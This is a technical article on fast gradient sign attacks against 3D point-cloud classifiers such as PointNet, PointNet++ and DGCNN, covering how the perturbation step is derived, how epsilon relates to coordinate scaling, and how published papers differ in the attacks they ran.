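# Fast gradient sign attacks on 3D point-cloud classifiers: setting the perturbation budget and measuring the loss of accuracy

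## Point clouds, the networks that classify them, and the fast gradient sign method

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space, usually taken from the surface of an object. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds, and software can also sample them from a digital model. A point-cloud classifier is a neural network that takes a point cloud and returns one label for the whole set, such as "chair" or "airplane".

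The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attacks a neural network by shifting each number in the input by the same small amount, epsilon, either up or down, whichever increases the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). According to Naderi and Bajić's survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), researchers first applied it to 3D data in 2019. The numbers in a point cloud are coordinates, so the attack moves the points through space.

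Anyone who runs the attack has to choose epsilon and then measure how much accuracy the classifier loses. Published figures for that loss are hard to compare because researchers have used the name FGSM for several different steps and have measured the loss in different ways.

### Point clouds and the usual test sets

A computer stores a cloud of $N$ points as an array with one row per point and three columns for the x, y and z coordinates. The order of the rows carries no meaning, so $N!$ different arrays describe the same cloud of $N$ distinct points.

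An attack on an image can change a pixel's brightness within a known range, but not its place in the grid. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes clipping an attacked 8-bit image back to values between 0 and 255. In the experiments discussed here, a point has only a position, and only the researcher's choice of scaling limits how large its coordinates can be.

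The usual benchmark is ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models of mostly man-made objects in 40 classes, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. The models are surfaces made of flat faces, so researchers must first sample points from them. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, drew 1,024 points from each model, uniformly by surface area, and scaled the cloud to fit a unit sphere. Later work copied this preparation, with the cloud centred at the origin. Every coordinate then lies between −1 and 1, and no object is more than 2 units across. An epsilon of 0.05 is therefore one fortieth of the greatest possible width. During training, Qi and colleagues also jittered every point with random noise of standard deviation 0.02, so a network trained by their recipe has already been exposed to random displacements of about that size.

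A second common data set is a 16-class subset of ShapeNet, a larger collection of synthetic models that Naderi and Bajić list with 55 classes. The subset holds 16,881 shapes. Its annotators labelled the parts of each object, such as a chair's legs or a cup's handle, but researchers can also use it to classify whole objects. The classes vary widely in size, with 5,271 tables and 3,758 chairs but only 55 caps and 66 rockets. Tables and chairs make up more than half of the shapes, so overall accuracy on this set depends heavily on those two classes.

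A 16-class experiment may use ModelNet40 instead of ShapeNet. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) picked 16 classes out of ModelNet40 by hand and named the result ModelNet-Unique. They did this because even people find some of the 40 classes, such as chair and stool, hard to tell apart, so an attack that makes a classifier confuse them is not very significant.

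### PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN

An ordinary network that reads the array row by row has to classify the same cloud correctly in every possible row order. Qi and colleagues tested such a network on ModelNet40 and got 24.2% accuracy. Sorting the rows first raised accuracy to 45.0%, which is still poor, because a slight movement of the points can change the sorted order.

Their own network, PointNet, avoids the problem in three steps. A small network $h$ takes the three coordinates of one point and returns a list of features, 1,024 numbers in the standard version. It has the same weights for every point and treats each point alone. PointNet then goes through the 1,024 feature channels and keeps, for each channel, the largest value that any point reached. This step, max-pooling, leaves a single list of 1,024 numbers however many points went in. A second network, $\gamma$, turns that list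 into one score per class. For a cloud $X$ with points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the whole calculation is

$$f(X) = \gamma\left(\max_{i=1,\dots,N} h(x_i)\right),$$

where the maximum runs separately over each channel.

Suppose a cloud has three points, with values 0.2, 1.9 and 0.4 in some channel. The pooled value is the maximum, 1.9, so the order of the rows does not affect it. The other two points contribute nothing to that channel. Points that supply the maximum in at least one channel are the critical points of the cloud, and in this basic form of the network they alone determine the output.

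Qi and colleagues' basic network reached 87.1% accuracy with max-pooling and 83.8% when they averaged over points instead. The full PointNet adds two alignment subnetworks. Each takes the whole cloud as input, predicts a matrix (3 by 3 for the coordinates, 64 by 64 for the features partway through $h$) and multiplies every point by it, to bring objects into a common pose. The subnetworks raised accuracy to 89.2%. Because the predicted matrices depend on the whole cloud, moving one point in the full network can alter the features of all the others.

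PointNet has no step that processes small neighbourhoods of points. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) added one. The network selects well-spread centre points, gathers the points within a fixed radius of each, and runs a small PointNet on every group, with coordinates measured from the group's centre. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats the procedure with a larger radius. Accuracy on ModelNet40 rose to 90.7% using the same 1,024 input points.

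*Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) presents DGCNN, a graph convolutional network that links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours. For each link, it computes features from the point's position and the offset to the neighbour, then keeps the largest value in each channel across these links. Each later layer links points with similar features instead, so points on two legs of a table can become neighbours even though they are far apart. DGCNN reached 92.9% accuracy. Naderi and Bajić found that researchers attack PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN more often than any other point-cloud classifier.

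### Deriving the step

Training a classifier requires a loss, a number that increases as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. A common choice is cross-entropy, $J = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the true label $y$. The loss is about 0.1 when $p_y = 0.9$ and about 2.3 when $p_y = 0.1$.

Training computes how $J$ changes with the network's weights and adjusts them to lower it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how $J$ changes with the input. The input gradient $g = \nabla_X J$ has the same shape as the cloud, $N$ rows by three columns, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as one coordinate of one point increases. For 1,024 points, the gradient has 3,072 entries, and one backward pass through the network computes all of them.

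The computation needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and its weights. The attack here is also untargeted: any wrong label counts as success. (In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and steps so as to lower the loss for that label.)

Now let the attacker add a perturbation $\eta$ to the cloud, under the rule that no coordinate may change by more than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with its linear approximation around the clean input. Written for a cloud, with $i$ for the point and $k$ for the axis, it is

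$$J(X+\eta) \approx J(X) + \sum_{i,k} g_{ik}\,\eta_{ik}, \qquad |\eta_{ik}| \le \epsilon .$$

The first term is fixed, so the attacker wants the sum as large as possible. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, and spending all of it on one coordinate takes nothing away from the rest. Each term can therefore be maximised by itself. No term can exceed $\epsilon |g_{ik}|$, and it reaches that value when $\eta_{ik}$ is $+\epsilon$ for a positive gradient and $-\epsilon$ for a negative one. Where the gradient is exactly zero the choice makes no difference to the sum, and the sign function, which is zero there, leaves the coordinate alone. Together this gives

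$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J),$$

and the predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon \sum |g_{ik}|$.

The size of each gradient entry does not affect the step. A coordinate that hardly affects the loss moves as far as the one that affects it most, because under this rule moving one coordinate does not reduce how far the others may move. If the rule instead limits the perturbation's total Euclidean length, the same linear argument gives a step along the gradient itself. Liu and colleagues ran variants of this kind on point clouds.

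Papers sometimes describe the same attack differently. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a step that lowers the probability of the true class, $p_y$, while Liu and colleagues describe one that raises the cross-entropy, $J$. Since $\nabla J = -\nabla p_y / p_y$ and $p_y$ is positive, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so lowering $p_y$ and raising $J$ move the points in the same direction.

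Goodfellow and colleagues used the formula for the rise in the loss to explain why tiny changes can do so much harm. If the input has $n$ coordinates and the average absolute gradient is $m$, the linear approximation predicts that the loss rises by $\epsilon m n$. This rise grows with $n$, even though no coordinate changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size has an expected product of zero with any fixed vector, so its effects on the loss tend to cancel. Qi and colleagues reported that PointNet lost only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points of accuracy when they removed half of the points, depending on how they chose them, and that it also withstood Gaussian noise on the coordinates. Neither change was designed to raise the loss, so these tests are weak evidence that PointNet would withstand a step that changes every coordinate to raise it.

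The derivation shows only that FGSM's sign step is the most damaging change within the limit for the linear approximation. The step is also the worst case for logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99% at an epsilon of 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1. At the same epsilon, a deeper network classifying all ten digits got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong. They took results like this to suggest that deep networks are also close to linear.

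A later test went against that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along the line from a clean input to its FGSM counterpart. The two ends lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, and there was more non-linearity along that line than along a random one. So the attack can work well even if the reason first given for it is wrong, or at least incomplete. The formula therefore cannot predict how much accuracy a given epsilon will remove from a point-cloud classifier, which has to be measured by experiment. A gradient computed at the clean cloud may also no longer be accurate by the end of a large step.

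### Three ways to count the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test clouds that the network classifies correctly. The figures above for PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN are overall accuracies, which weight every test cloud equally. Some papers also average the accuracies of the individual classes, which gives lower numbers on ModelNet40 (86.2% instead of 89.2% for PointNet).

Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy under attack, which is the share of all test clouds that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Liu and colleagues report a success rate for their ModelNet40 attacks, which is the share of attacked clouds that become misclassified. They attack only clouds that the network had classified correctly, which made up about 90% of the clouds for the full 40 classes and about 96% for ModelNet-Unique. Naderi and Bajić define the success rate as the percentage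 of times that an attack succeeds, which does not specify whether clouds that the network had already misclassified are counted.

When the success rate covers only clouds that were correct before, converting is easy. Write $A$ for clean accuracy and $S$ for the success rate. Out of every 100 test clouds, $100A$ start out correct, and the attack leaves a share $1 - S$ of them standing, so

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = A\,(1 - S), \qquad S = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{A}.$$

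An attack with a success rate of 40% leaves 54% of all clouds correctly classified if the clean accuracy is 90%, and 57.6% if it is 96%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would give 60% in both cases, which overstates the accuracy under attack. Conversely, if a PointNet's accuracy falls from 89.2% to 44.6%, it has lost half of the clouds it had classified correctly, so the success rate is 50%.

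The conversion assumes that clouds misclassified before the attack stay misclassified. This holds if the attacker leaves them unchanged. If the attacker perturbs every test cloud, a share $r$ of the misclassified ones might become correctly classified, which adds $(1 - A)\,r$ to the accuracy under attack. With a clean accuracy $A$ of 90%, even an $r$ of 10% adds only one percentage point, and $r$ should be small because the step is meant to make the true label less likely.

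## How one gradient step moves the points of a cloud

A one-step attack runs the network forward twice and backward once. The attacker feeds the clean cloud to the classifier and computes the loss from the probability of the true label. A backward pass gives the input gradient. The attacker converts the gradient into a displacement for every point, adds the displacements to the coordinates and runs the classifier again on the moved cloud. The attack succeeds if the new label is wrong.

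The attack neither adds nor removes points, so each row of the moved cloud holds the same point as the corresponding row of the clean cloud. The attacker computes the gradient only once, on the clean cloud. Any change in the network's behavior caused by moving the points therefore appears only in the second forward pass, which runs on the moved cloud.

### Why the order of the rows does not matter

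An attack on a set of points should move the tip of an airplane's wing to the same place whether a program stores it in row 3 or row 800.

With PointNet it does. Write $P$ for a matrix that reorders the rows of a cloud. PointNet gives $PX$ and $X$ the same class scores, so $J(PX) = J(X)$ for every cloud $X$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $X$ gives $P^\top (\nabla J)(PX) = (\nabla J)(X)$, and because $PP^\top$ is the identity,

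$$(\nabla J)(PX) = P\,(\nabla J)(X).$$

Reordering the points in the cloud therefore reorders the rows of the gradient in the same way, without changing their values. The sign function works on each entry separately, so the displacements are reordered in the same way too. Shuffling the points before the attack and restoring their order afterward moves each point to the same place as attacking the original cloud.

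This argument requires a network whose output doesn't depend on row order. PointNet++ picks its centres one at a time, each as far as possible from those already picked, and it has to start from some point. If a program always starts from the first row, reordering the rows can change the centres, and therefore the output and the gradient.

### Which points move in PointNet

Max-pooling decides which points have a gradient at all. In the basic PointNet, let $u_c$ be the pooled value of channel $c$, and let $W_i$ be the set of channels in which point $i$ supplies the maximum. By the chain rule, the gradient for point $i$ is

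$$g_i = \sum_{c \in W_i} \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_c}\, \nabla h_c(x_i).$$

Each term in a point's gradient is the effect of a pooled value on the loss, multiplied by the effect of the point's position on that value. A point that supplies no maximum has no terms, so its gradient is exactly zero, because moving it very slightly changes no pooled value. Zhang and colleagues state the same property for the features just before pooling, where the gradient is nonzero only at the critical points. If the network averaged over the points instead, every point would contribute to every channel and hardly any gradient would be exactly zero.

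More points have a nonzero gradient in the full PointNet, because each of its two alignment subnetworks also has a max-pooling step. A point that supplies a maximum in one of these steps affects the predicted matrix, and through it every other point, so it has a nonzero gradient even if it supplies no maximum in the main pooling step.

Liu and colleagues attacked PointNet on ModelNet-Unique with a step that moves each point with a nonzero gradient by 0.05. They do not report how many points moved, but they do report that the displacement of the whole cloud had an average Euclidean length of 1.2, which gives a rough count. If $m$ points each move 0.05, that length is $0.05\sqrt{m}$, so $m$ is about $(1.2/0.05)^2 = 576$ of the 1,024 points. Because 1.2 is rounded, $m$ could be anywhere from about 530 to 625. A little over half of the points therefore move, and the rest stay where they were.

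The half of the points that move are the critical points. Zhang and colleagues observed that these often lie on the edges and corners of an object, so the step tends to disturb its outline.

Points that stay in place can limit the damage. In the earlier channel with the values 0.2, 1.9 and 0.4, the pooled value cannot drop below 0.4 while the point with that value stays in place, because that point supplies the maximum once the 1.9 falls below it. The linear approximation ignores this limit and lets the pooled value fall as far as the highest point's value does. It can therefore overestimate the rise in loss when the step works by lowering a pooled value. There is no such limit on how far a pooled value can rise. A moved point may also exceed the old maximum in a channel where it had no influence before, which cannot be predicted from the gradient at the clean cloud.

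Liu and colleagues argue that point-cloud networks are inherently more robust than image classifiers partly because max-pooling hides points. That is plausible for a single step, given the limit just described, but they did not test it by replacing the max-pooling, so they have not shown how much of the robustness comes from it.

### What the gradient leaves out in PointNet++ and DGCNN

PointNet++ selects groups of points and DGCNN selects neighbours for each point, and both store their selections as lists of row numbers. A small movement of the points usually leaves a list the same, but the list changes abruptly when one point becomes closer than another. Between those changes the derivative of the list is zero, so the backward pass treats every list as fixed.

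With the neighbour lists held fixed, PointNet++ and DGCNN still give a usable gradient, and a point can affect the loss in more ways than in PointNet. In PointNet++, moving a group's centre changes the offset of every member, so a centre can have a gradient even when max pooling selects none of its own features. In DGCNN, a point affects the edge features of every other point whose list includes it.

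On the second forward pass, the network selects the centres and neighbours again. Suppose a group has a radius of 0.2 and one of its points lies 0.19 from the centre. A step of 0.05 directly away from the centre moves that point to 0.24, outside the group, so the group loses that point's features. The gradient accounted only for a smooth change in those features. The centres can change as well. PointNet++ picks each centre based on the ones before it, so one different pick can change many later ones. In DGCNN, a change in the first layer's neighbours changes the features, which can then change the neighbours in the next layer.

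These jumps might help or hinder the attacker. Zhang and colleagues ran a repeated-step attack, which recomputes the gradient after every step, on all three networks. PointNet++ was less robust than PointNet, although it is more accurate on clean clouds. They conjectured that its features work well on the neighbourhoods of natural objects but less well on neighbourhoods built from an attacked cloud. DGCNN was more robust than either. They suggested that this was due to "shattered gradients", a term from work on image classifiers for gradients that give the attacker a wrong direction because some operation in the network is not smooth.

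It matters which of the two explanations is right. If DGCNN's gradients are misleading, part of its apparent robustness is a failure of the attack, and an attacker with a better estimate of the gradient could do more harm. But the three networks differ in many ways besides their neighbour lists. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the lists by classifying the moved cloud twice, once with new lists and once with the clean cloud's lists. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison, so both explanations are still guesses.

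### Three ways to turn a gradient into a step

Liu and colleagues give three updates, each of which puts a displacement on the surface of a ball of radius $\epsilon$. The ball applies to each coordinate, each point or the whole cloud, depending on the update. Here $g_i$ denotes the three gradient entries of point $i$, $g$ the gradient of the whole cloud and $\delta_i$ the displacement of point $i$.

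The sign step is the literal FGSM update derived earlier, written here for one point:

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i).$$

The per-point normalised step, which Liu and colleagues call the "normalized gradient $L_2$ method", moves every point with a nonzero gradient by the same Euclidean distance:

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2}.$$

The whole-cloud normalised step, their "gradient $L_2$ method", divides by the length of the entire gradient instead:

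$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \|g\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \|g_j\|_2^2}.$$

Here the displacement of the whole cloud has length $\epsilon$, and each point gets a share in proportion to its own gradient.

All three steps are optimal for the linear approximation, each under its own limit. If a point may move a distance of $\epsilon$ in any direction, the predicted rise in the loss is greatest when it moves along its gradient, which is the per-point step. The same reasoning applied to all $3N$ coordinates at once gives the whole-cloud step. The predicted rises are $\epsilon\sum|g_{ik}|$ for the sign step, $\epsilon\sum\|g_i\|_2$ for the per-point step and $\epsilon\|g\|_2$ for the whole-cloud step. For the same $\epsilon$, the rise for the sign step is at least as large as for the per-point step, which is at least as large as for the whole-cloud step, but the comparison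 is unfair because the same $\epsilon$ allows very different amounts of movement.

The per-point formula divides zero by zero when max-pooling discards all of a point's features. A program has to set that point's displacement to zero explicitly, or add a tiny constant to the denominator, which has the same effect.

The sign step restricts direction the most. When all three gradient entries of a point are nonzero, the point can move only towards one of the eight corners of a cube around it, and it travels $\epsilon\sqrt{3}$, or about $1.73\epsilon$. Entries that are exactly zero add 12 directions within a coordinate plane and 6 along an axis, but trained networks rarely produce a zero in just one entry. If a gradient points almost along the x axis, with tiny entries for y and z, the sign step still moves the point along a diagonal, nearly 55 degrees away from the gradient.

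The sign step also depends on the orientation of the axes. A gradient along the x axis moves the point by $\epsilon$. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees about z, the same gradient has two equal entries and moves the point by $1.41\epsilon$. This problem does not arise with images, because there is no reason to rotate pixel brightness values into one another. Both normalised steps give the same movement in any set of axes.

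The whole-cloud step can follow any direction, but it creates outliers because only the budget for the entire cloud limits how far one point can move. If a single point accounts for half of the squared length of the gradient, it moves $0.71\epsilon$, while the hundreds of other moving points share the other half of the squared budget. Liu and colleagues used an $\epsilon$ of 1 for this step, so such a point would move 0.71 in a cloud at most 2 units across, far enough to sit visibly apart from the object.

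Two proposed methods aim to make the changes less visible, but results for both were reported only with repeated steps. One method projects each moved point back onto the plane of the triangle from which it was sampled, then clips it to the triangle's edges. The surface keeps its shape, and only the density of the points changes. This method needs the CAD model, which a scanner does not provide.

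The other one clips each point's displacement to the average distance between neighbouring points in the clean cloud. However, its printed formula rescales every displacement to exactly that length, including shorter ones that clipping would leave unchanged. Applying this formula to a single whole-cloud step would turn that step into the per-point step with $\epsilon$ equal to the average spacing.

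### A cloud of three points

Suppose a cloud has three points and the backward pass gives these gradients of the loss:

$$g_1 = (0.8,\,-0.1,\,0), \qquad g_2 = (0,\,0,\,0), \qquad g_3 = (-0.02,\,0.3,\,0.01).$$

Max-pooling has hidden point 2. The budget $\epsilon$ is 0.05 for all three updates.

The sign step uses only the sign of each gradient component. The per-point step uses the length of each point's gradient, which is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.01} \approx 0.806$ for point 1 and $\sqrt{0.0004 + 0.09 + 0.0001} \approx 0.301$ for point 3. The whole-cloud step uses a single length for all the points, $\sqrt{0.65 + 0.0905} \approx 0.861$.

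| Update | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Length over the whole cloud | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (0.05, −0.05, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.112 | 0.062 |
| Per-point normalised step | (0.0496, −0.0062, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.0033, 0.0499, 0.0017) | 0.071 | 0.055 |
| Whole-cloud normalised step | (0.0465, −0.0058, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.0012, 0.0174, 0.0006) | 0.050 | 0.043 |

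Under the sign step, point 3 moves 0.087 and point 1 only 0.071, although the gradient of point 1 is more than twice as long. The z entry of that gradient is zero, so point 1 moves along two axes instead of three. The x and z coordinates of point 3 each move the full 0.05 but together contribute only 0.0015 of the 0.0165 that the point adds to the predicted rise.

The per-point step moves each point by 0.05, almost entirely along the axes that most affect the loss. The whole-cloud step moves point 1 by 0.047 and point 3 by 0.017, in proportion to their gradients. Its predicted rise in loss is the smallest in the table but the largest per unit of distance moved, at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for the per-point step and 0.55 for the sign step.

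The three updates use only the direction of the gradient or the relative sizes of its entries, so multiplying all the gradients by ten would leave every displacement in the table unchanged.

Point 2 does not move only because common numerical libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch define the sign of zero as zero. Zhang and colleagues define a sign function that returns +1 at zero. The update they print subtracts the sign of the gradient of the true-class output, so a step of 0.05 would move point 2 by (−0.05, −0.05, −0.05). In a real cloud, hundreds of points with zero gradient would move along the same diagonal, and some might then supply new maxima and change the output. The definition did not affect their results because they ran a different update.

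### What researchers ran under the name FGSM

Liu and colleagues introduce the attacks with the sign formula but report no results for the sign step, which is literal FGSM. They set it aside because it restricts how each point can move. The one-step attacks in their tables are "fast gradient $L_2$", which is the whole-cloud step, and "normalized fast gradient $L_2$", which is the per-point step.

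The lengths they report are a partial check. The whole-cloud step with an $\epsilon$ of 1 should displace the cloud by a length of exactly 1, and they report an average of 1.0. The 1.2 for the per-point step is less decisive, because it fits both 576 points that each move 0.05 and a sign step that moves 192 points by 0.05 along all three axes. For the per-point attack, the evidence is the name in the tables and the formula in the text.

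By contrast, the README of the released code (Liu, 2018, *3D Point Cloud Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*) lists "Fast/iterative gradient sign" among the attacks and names neither normalised step. The paper's formulas and table rows are stronger evidence than a short list of highlights, so the paper is the better guide to what its numbers measure. But a researcher who reuses the repository should check the update in the source files before calling the result a sign step.

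Zhang and colleagues, whose paper Naderi and Bajić cite as Yang et al., also print a sign formula and label it FGSM. In their experiments, however, they divide the gradient by its Euclidean length instead, which they report attacked better and converged more stably. This attack, which they call the Pointwise Gradient method, takes repeated steps, and its budget is a Chamfer distance, which is based on each point's distance to the nearest point of the other cloud. Their results therefore come from an attack that differs from literal FGSM in the direction of the step, the number of steps and the meaning of the budget.

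The word "pointwise" suggests that that attack normalises the gradient separately for every point, but the printed formula divides by the length of the gradient of the whole cloud. The formula also computes each new cloud from the gradient at that same new cloud, which is circular and presumably a misprint for the gradient at the previous cloud. The paper gives no step size, number of steps or link to the attack code, so another researcher could not reproduce the exact sequence of steps from it.

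The survey by Naderi and Bajić obscures these differences. It gives the sign formula under the heading "3D Fast Gradient Sign Method" and credits the extension to both groups. It also reproduces pictures of clouds that Zhang and colleagues had attacked with the Pointwise Gradient method, but labels them 3D FGSM. A reader who matches the pictures to the formula would mistake the result of many normalised steps for that of one sign step.

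Liu and colleagues wrote, from preliminary tests, that the repeated versions of their three methods differ little in success rate. The survey also applies this to the methods in general, but in the one-step results the whole-cloud step succeeded more often than the per-point step on both networks and both sets of classes. The budgets were not matched, so this does not show that the whole-cloud step has the better direction.

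Later names are no more precise. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) lists PGD and IFGM, an iterative fast gradient method, as separate attacks but cites the same work for both. The term "gradient method" without "sign" doesn't specify which normalisation the attacker used, if any.

The hardest case to settle comes from another group. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-PointNet*, proposed a way of training PointNet to resist attack, and tested it against what they call FGSM applied directly to point clouds. Their formula has no sign function:

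$$x_p = x + \epsilon \nabla_x(\theta, x, y).$$

The formula also omits the loss, so it may just be carelessly written. But the sentence before it describes adding the gradients to the cloud and doesn't mention signs either. Elsewhere the paper describes a bounded perturbation with $\epsilon \le 0.1$, which fits a sign step but not the formula, because a raw gradient can have any size.

Unlike the three updates above, a raw gradient step keeps the scale of the gradient. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the true class's score has size $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the true class. This size is 0.5 when $p_y$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $p_y$ is 0.99, so the second cloud moves one fiftieth as far as the first, other things being equal. Zhang, Liang and colleagues report that their normally trained network gave clean clouds probabilities between 0.99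 and 1.0, so a raw gradient step might barely move most of their clouds. Averaging the loss over a batch of 32 clouds also divides each raw gradient by 32, but leaves a sign step unchanged.

They took the modest loss of accuracy in their test, about ten percentage points at an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, as confirmation that PointNet is harder to attack than ordinary image networks. The result is evidence for that view if they ran a sign step, but if they ran the formula as printed, it may show mainly that the points did not move very far. The paper doesn't link to any code that would show which one they ran.

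## What epsilon measures in point coordinates

An epsilon of 0.05 is a distance in the units the coordinates have after scaling, so readers need to know the scaling to interpret it. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) allows a change of 0.05 on ModelNet40 clouds whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1, so each coordinate can change by up to 2.5% of the width of that range. The same epsilon would be 5% of the width for coordinates between 0 and 1, and 5 centimetres on an unscaled laser scan in metres, whether the object was a cup or a truck.

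Bounds on point clouds and images are only weakly comparable, because pixel values have fixed limits, whereas a point, as Liu and colleagues note, can move by an arbitrary amount. A common bound for attacks on images is 8/255, which is 3.1% of the range when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A bound of 0.05 on point coordinates between −1 and 1 is 2.5% of the range, so it is slightly stricter by this measure. But the limits of −1 and 1 come from the scaling and depend on the clean object's farthest point, so an attacker who moves a point from (1, 0, 0) to (1.05, 0, 0) still has a valid input.

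Because point coordinates have no natural limit, an attack can push a point outside the unit sphere. Suppose it pushes one point out to a distance of 1.7 from the centre, and the program then rescales the cloud to fit the sphere. Every other point moves 41% closer to the centre, and the measured loss of accuracy now includes the effect of shrinking the object. To measure the effect of the attack step alone, a researcher has to scale the cloud before the attack and not rescale it afterwards.

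### Unit sphere or unit cube

*PointNet* and most later work scale each cloud to a unit sphere, but there is more than one way to do that. *Pedestrian Detection in 3D Point Clouds using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the usual recipe: subtract the mean of all the points, then divide by the distance from the centre to the farthest point. *IPC-Net* (2019) centres the object on its bounding box instead. (Its printed formula subtracts half the width of the box rather than the midpoint, and the two are equal only if the box starts at zero.)

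For lopsided objects, the choice of centre changes how large epsilon is relative to the object. Suppose a hammer is 1 unit long and has so many of its points near one end that their mean lies 0.2 from that end. The farthest point is 0.8 from the mean, so scaling that distance to 1 makes the hammer 1.25 units long, and an epsilon of 0.05 is 4% of its length. If the program uses the centre of the bounding box instead, the scaled hammer is about 2 units long and the same epsilon is 2.5% of its length.

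Another option is to fit the object into a cube that runs from −1 to 1 along each axis. If all three axes are scaled by the same factor, the object's longest side becomes 2 units. For a cabinet measuring 1 metre on every side, an epsilon of 0.05 then stands for 25 millimetres. In the unit sphere, the cabinet's 1.73-metre diagonal becomes 2 units, and the same epsilon stands for 43 millimetres. For a thin rod 1 metre long, both scalings give 25 millimetres. A fixed epsilon therefore stands for a distance 1 to 1.73 times as large in the unit sphere as in the cube, depending on the object's shape.

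A program can also scale the three axes separately. *Shrinking unit* (2022) may do this, since it scales "each point dimension" of its ModelNet10 clouds to the interval from −1 to 1. Separate scaling distorts the object. A tabletop 1 metre wide and 5 centimetres thick would become as thick as it is wide, and an epsilon of 0.05 would correspond to 25 millimetres of its original width but 1.25 millimetres of its original thickness.

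If a researcher says only that coordinates lie between −1 and 1, readers can't tell which scaling was used, because every cloud in the unit sphere also has coordinates in that range. The calculations below assume the unit sphere.

### Converting between the three steps

Even with the scaling fixed, the same epsilon allows different amounts of movement, depending on whether it limits each coordinate (the sign step), each point (the per-point step) or the whole cloud. Converting between these limits requires the length of the step across the whole cloud, which is the square root of the sum of the squared movements. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so a sign step has a length of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55.4\epsilon$. A per-point step has a length of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{1024} = 32\epsilon$.

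| Step | Epsilon | Movement of one coordinate | Movement of one point | Length over the whole cloud | Root mean square per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 0.05 | 0.05 | up to 0.087 | up to 2.77 | up to 0.087 |
| Per-point normalised step | 0.05 | up to 0.05 | 0.05 | up to 1.6 | up to 0.05 |
| Whole-cloud normalised step | 1 | up to 1 | up to 1 | 1 | 0.031 |

The steps in the first two rows reach their maximum lengths only if every point has a nonzero gradient, and the sign step reaches its maximum only if all 3,072 gradient entries are nonzero. For every row to have a maximum length of 1, epsilon would have to be 0.018 for the sign step and 0.031 for the per-point step.

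The last column is misleading for the whole-cloud step. An epsilon of 1 works out at 0.031 per point, but nearly all of the movement may be in one point. Sun and colleagues note that attacks with a limit on Euclidean length tend to move the points with the largest gradients and leave most others in place.

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, measured how unevenly the points can move. They searched, over many steps, for the displacement of smallest Euclidean length that would make PointNet choose a particular wrong class. The average length was 0.30, or 0.0095 per point (root mean square) over 1,024 points, but about 80% of the points moved less than 0.005. Even if each of those had moved the full 0.005, together they would account for only 22% of the squared length, so the remaining fifth of the points accounted for at least 78%. This attack was optimised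 rather than made in a single step, but it used the same kind of limit.

A saliency-map attack by Liu and colleagues picks a single point in each of ten rounds and moves each of its coordinates by 0.5. The point travels 0.87, nearly half the width of the object. Moving ten different points this way would give a total perturbation with an L2 length of 2.74, and the reported average is 2.6. A sign step of 0.05 on all 1,024 points has almost the same length, but no point moves more than 0.087. The sign step leaves the whole surface slightly rough, whereas the saliency-map attack leaves a few stray points far from the object.

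The whole-cloud limit also depends on the number of points. With 2,048 points, an epsilon of 1 allows a root mean square change of only 0.022 per point. In one of their attacks, Sun and colleagues avoid this by writing the limit on the length as $\delta\sqrt{3N}$, so that $\delta$ limits the root mean square change per coordinate, whatever the number of points. For 1,024 points, their smallest $\delta$, 0.08, allows a length of 4.4, which is 1.6 times the maximum length of a sign step with an epsilon of 0.05.

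A paper may test both kinds of limit without matching them. *AdvPC* (2019), which studies attacks that carry over from one network to another, uses limits from 0.01 to 0.75 on the maximum change and from 0.1 to 7 on the Euclidean length. If the first limit applies to each coordinate of a 1,024-point cloud, its smallest and largest values allow Euclidean lengths of up to 0.55 and 41.6. Both are more than five times the corresponding Euclidean limit, so a higher success rate under the maximum-change limit would be weak evidence of a better attack.

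### Using the conversion as a check

The earlier estimate that Liu and colleagues' per-point step moved about 576 of the 1,024 points uses this conversion. They report a length of 1.2, which is below the maximum of 1.6.

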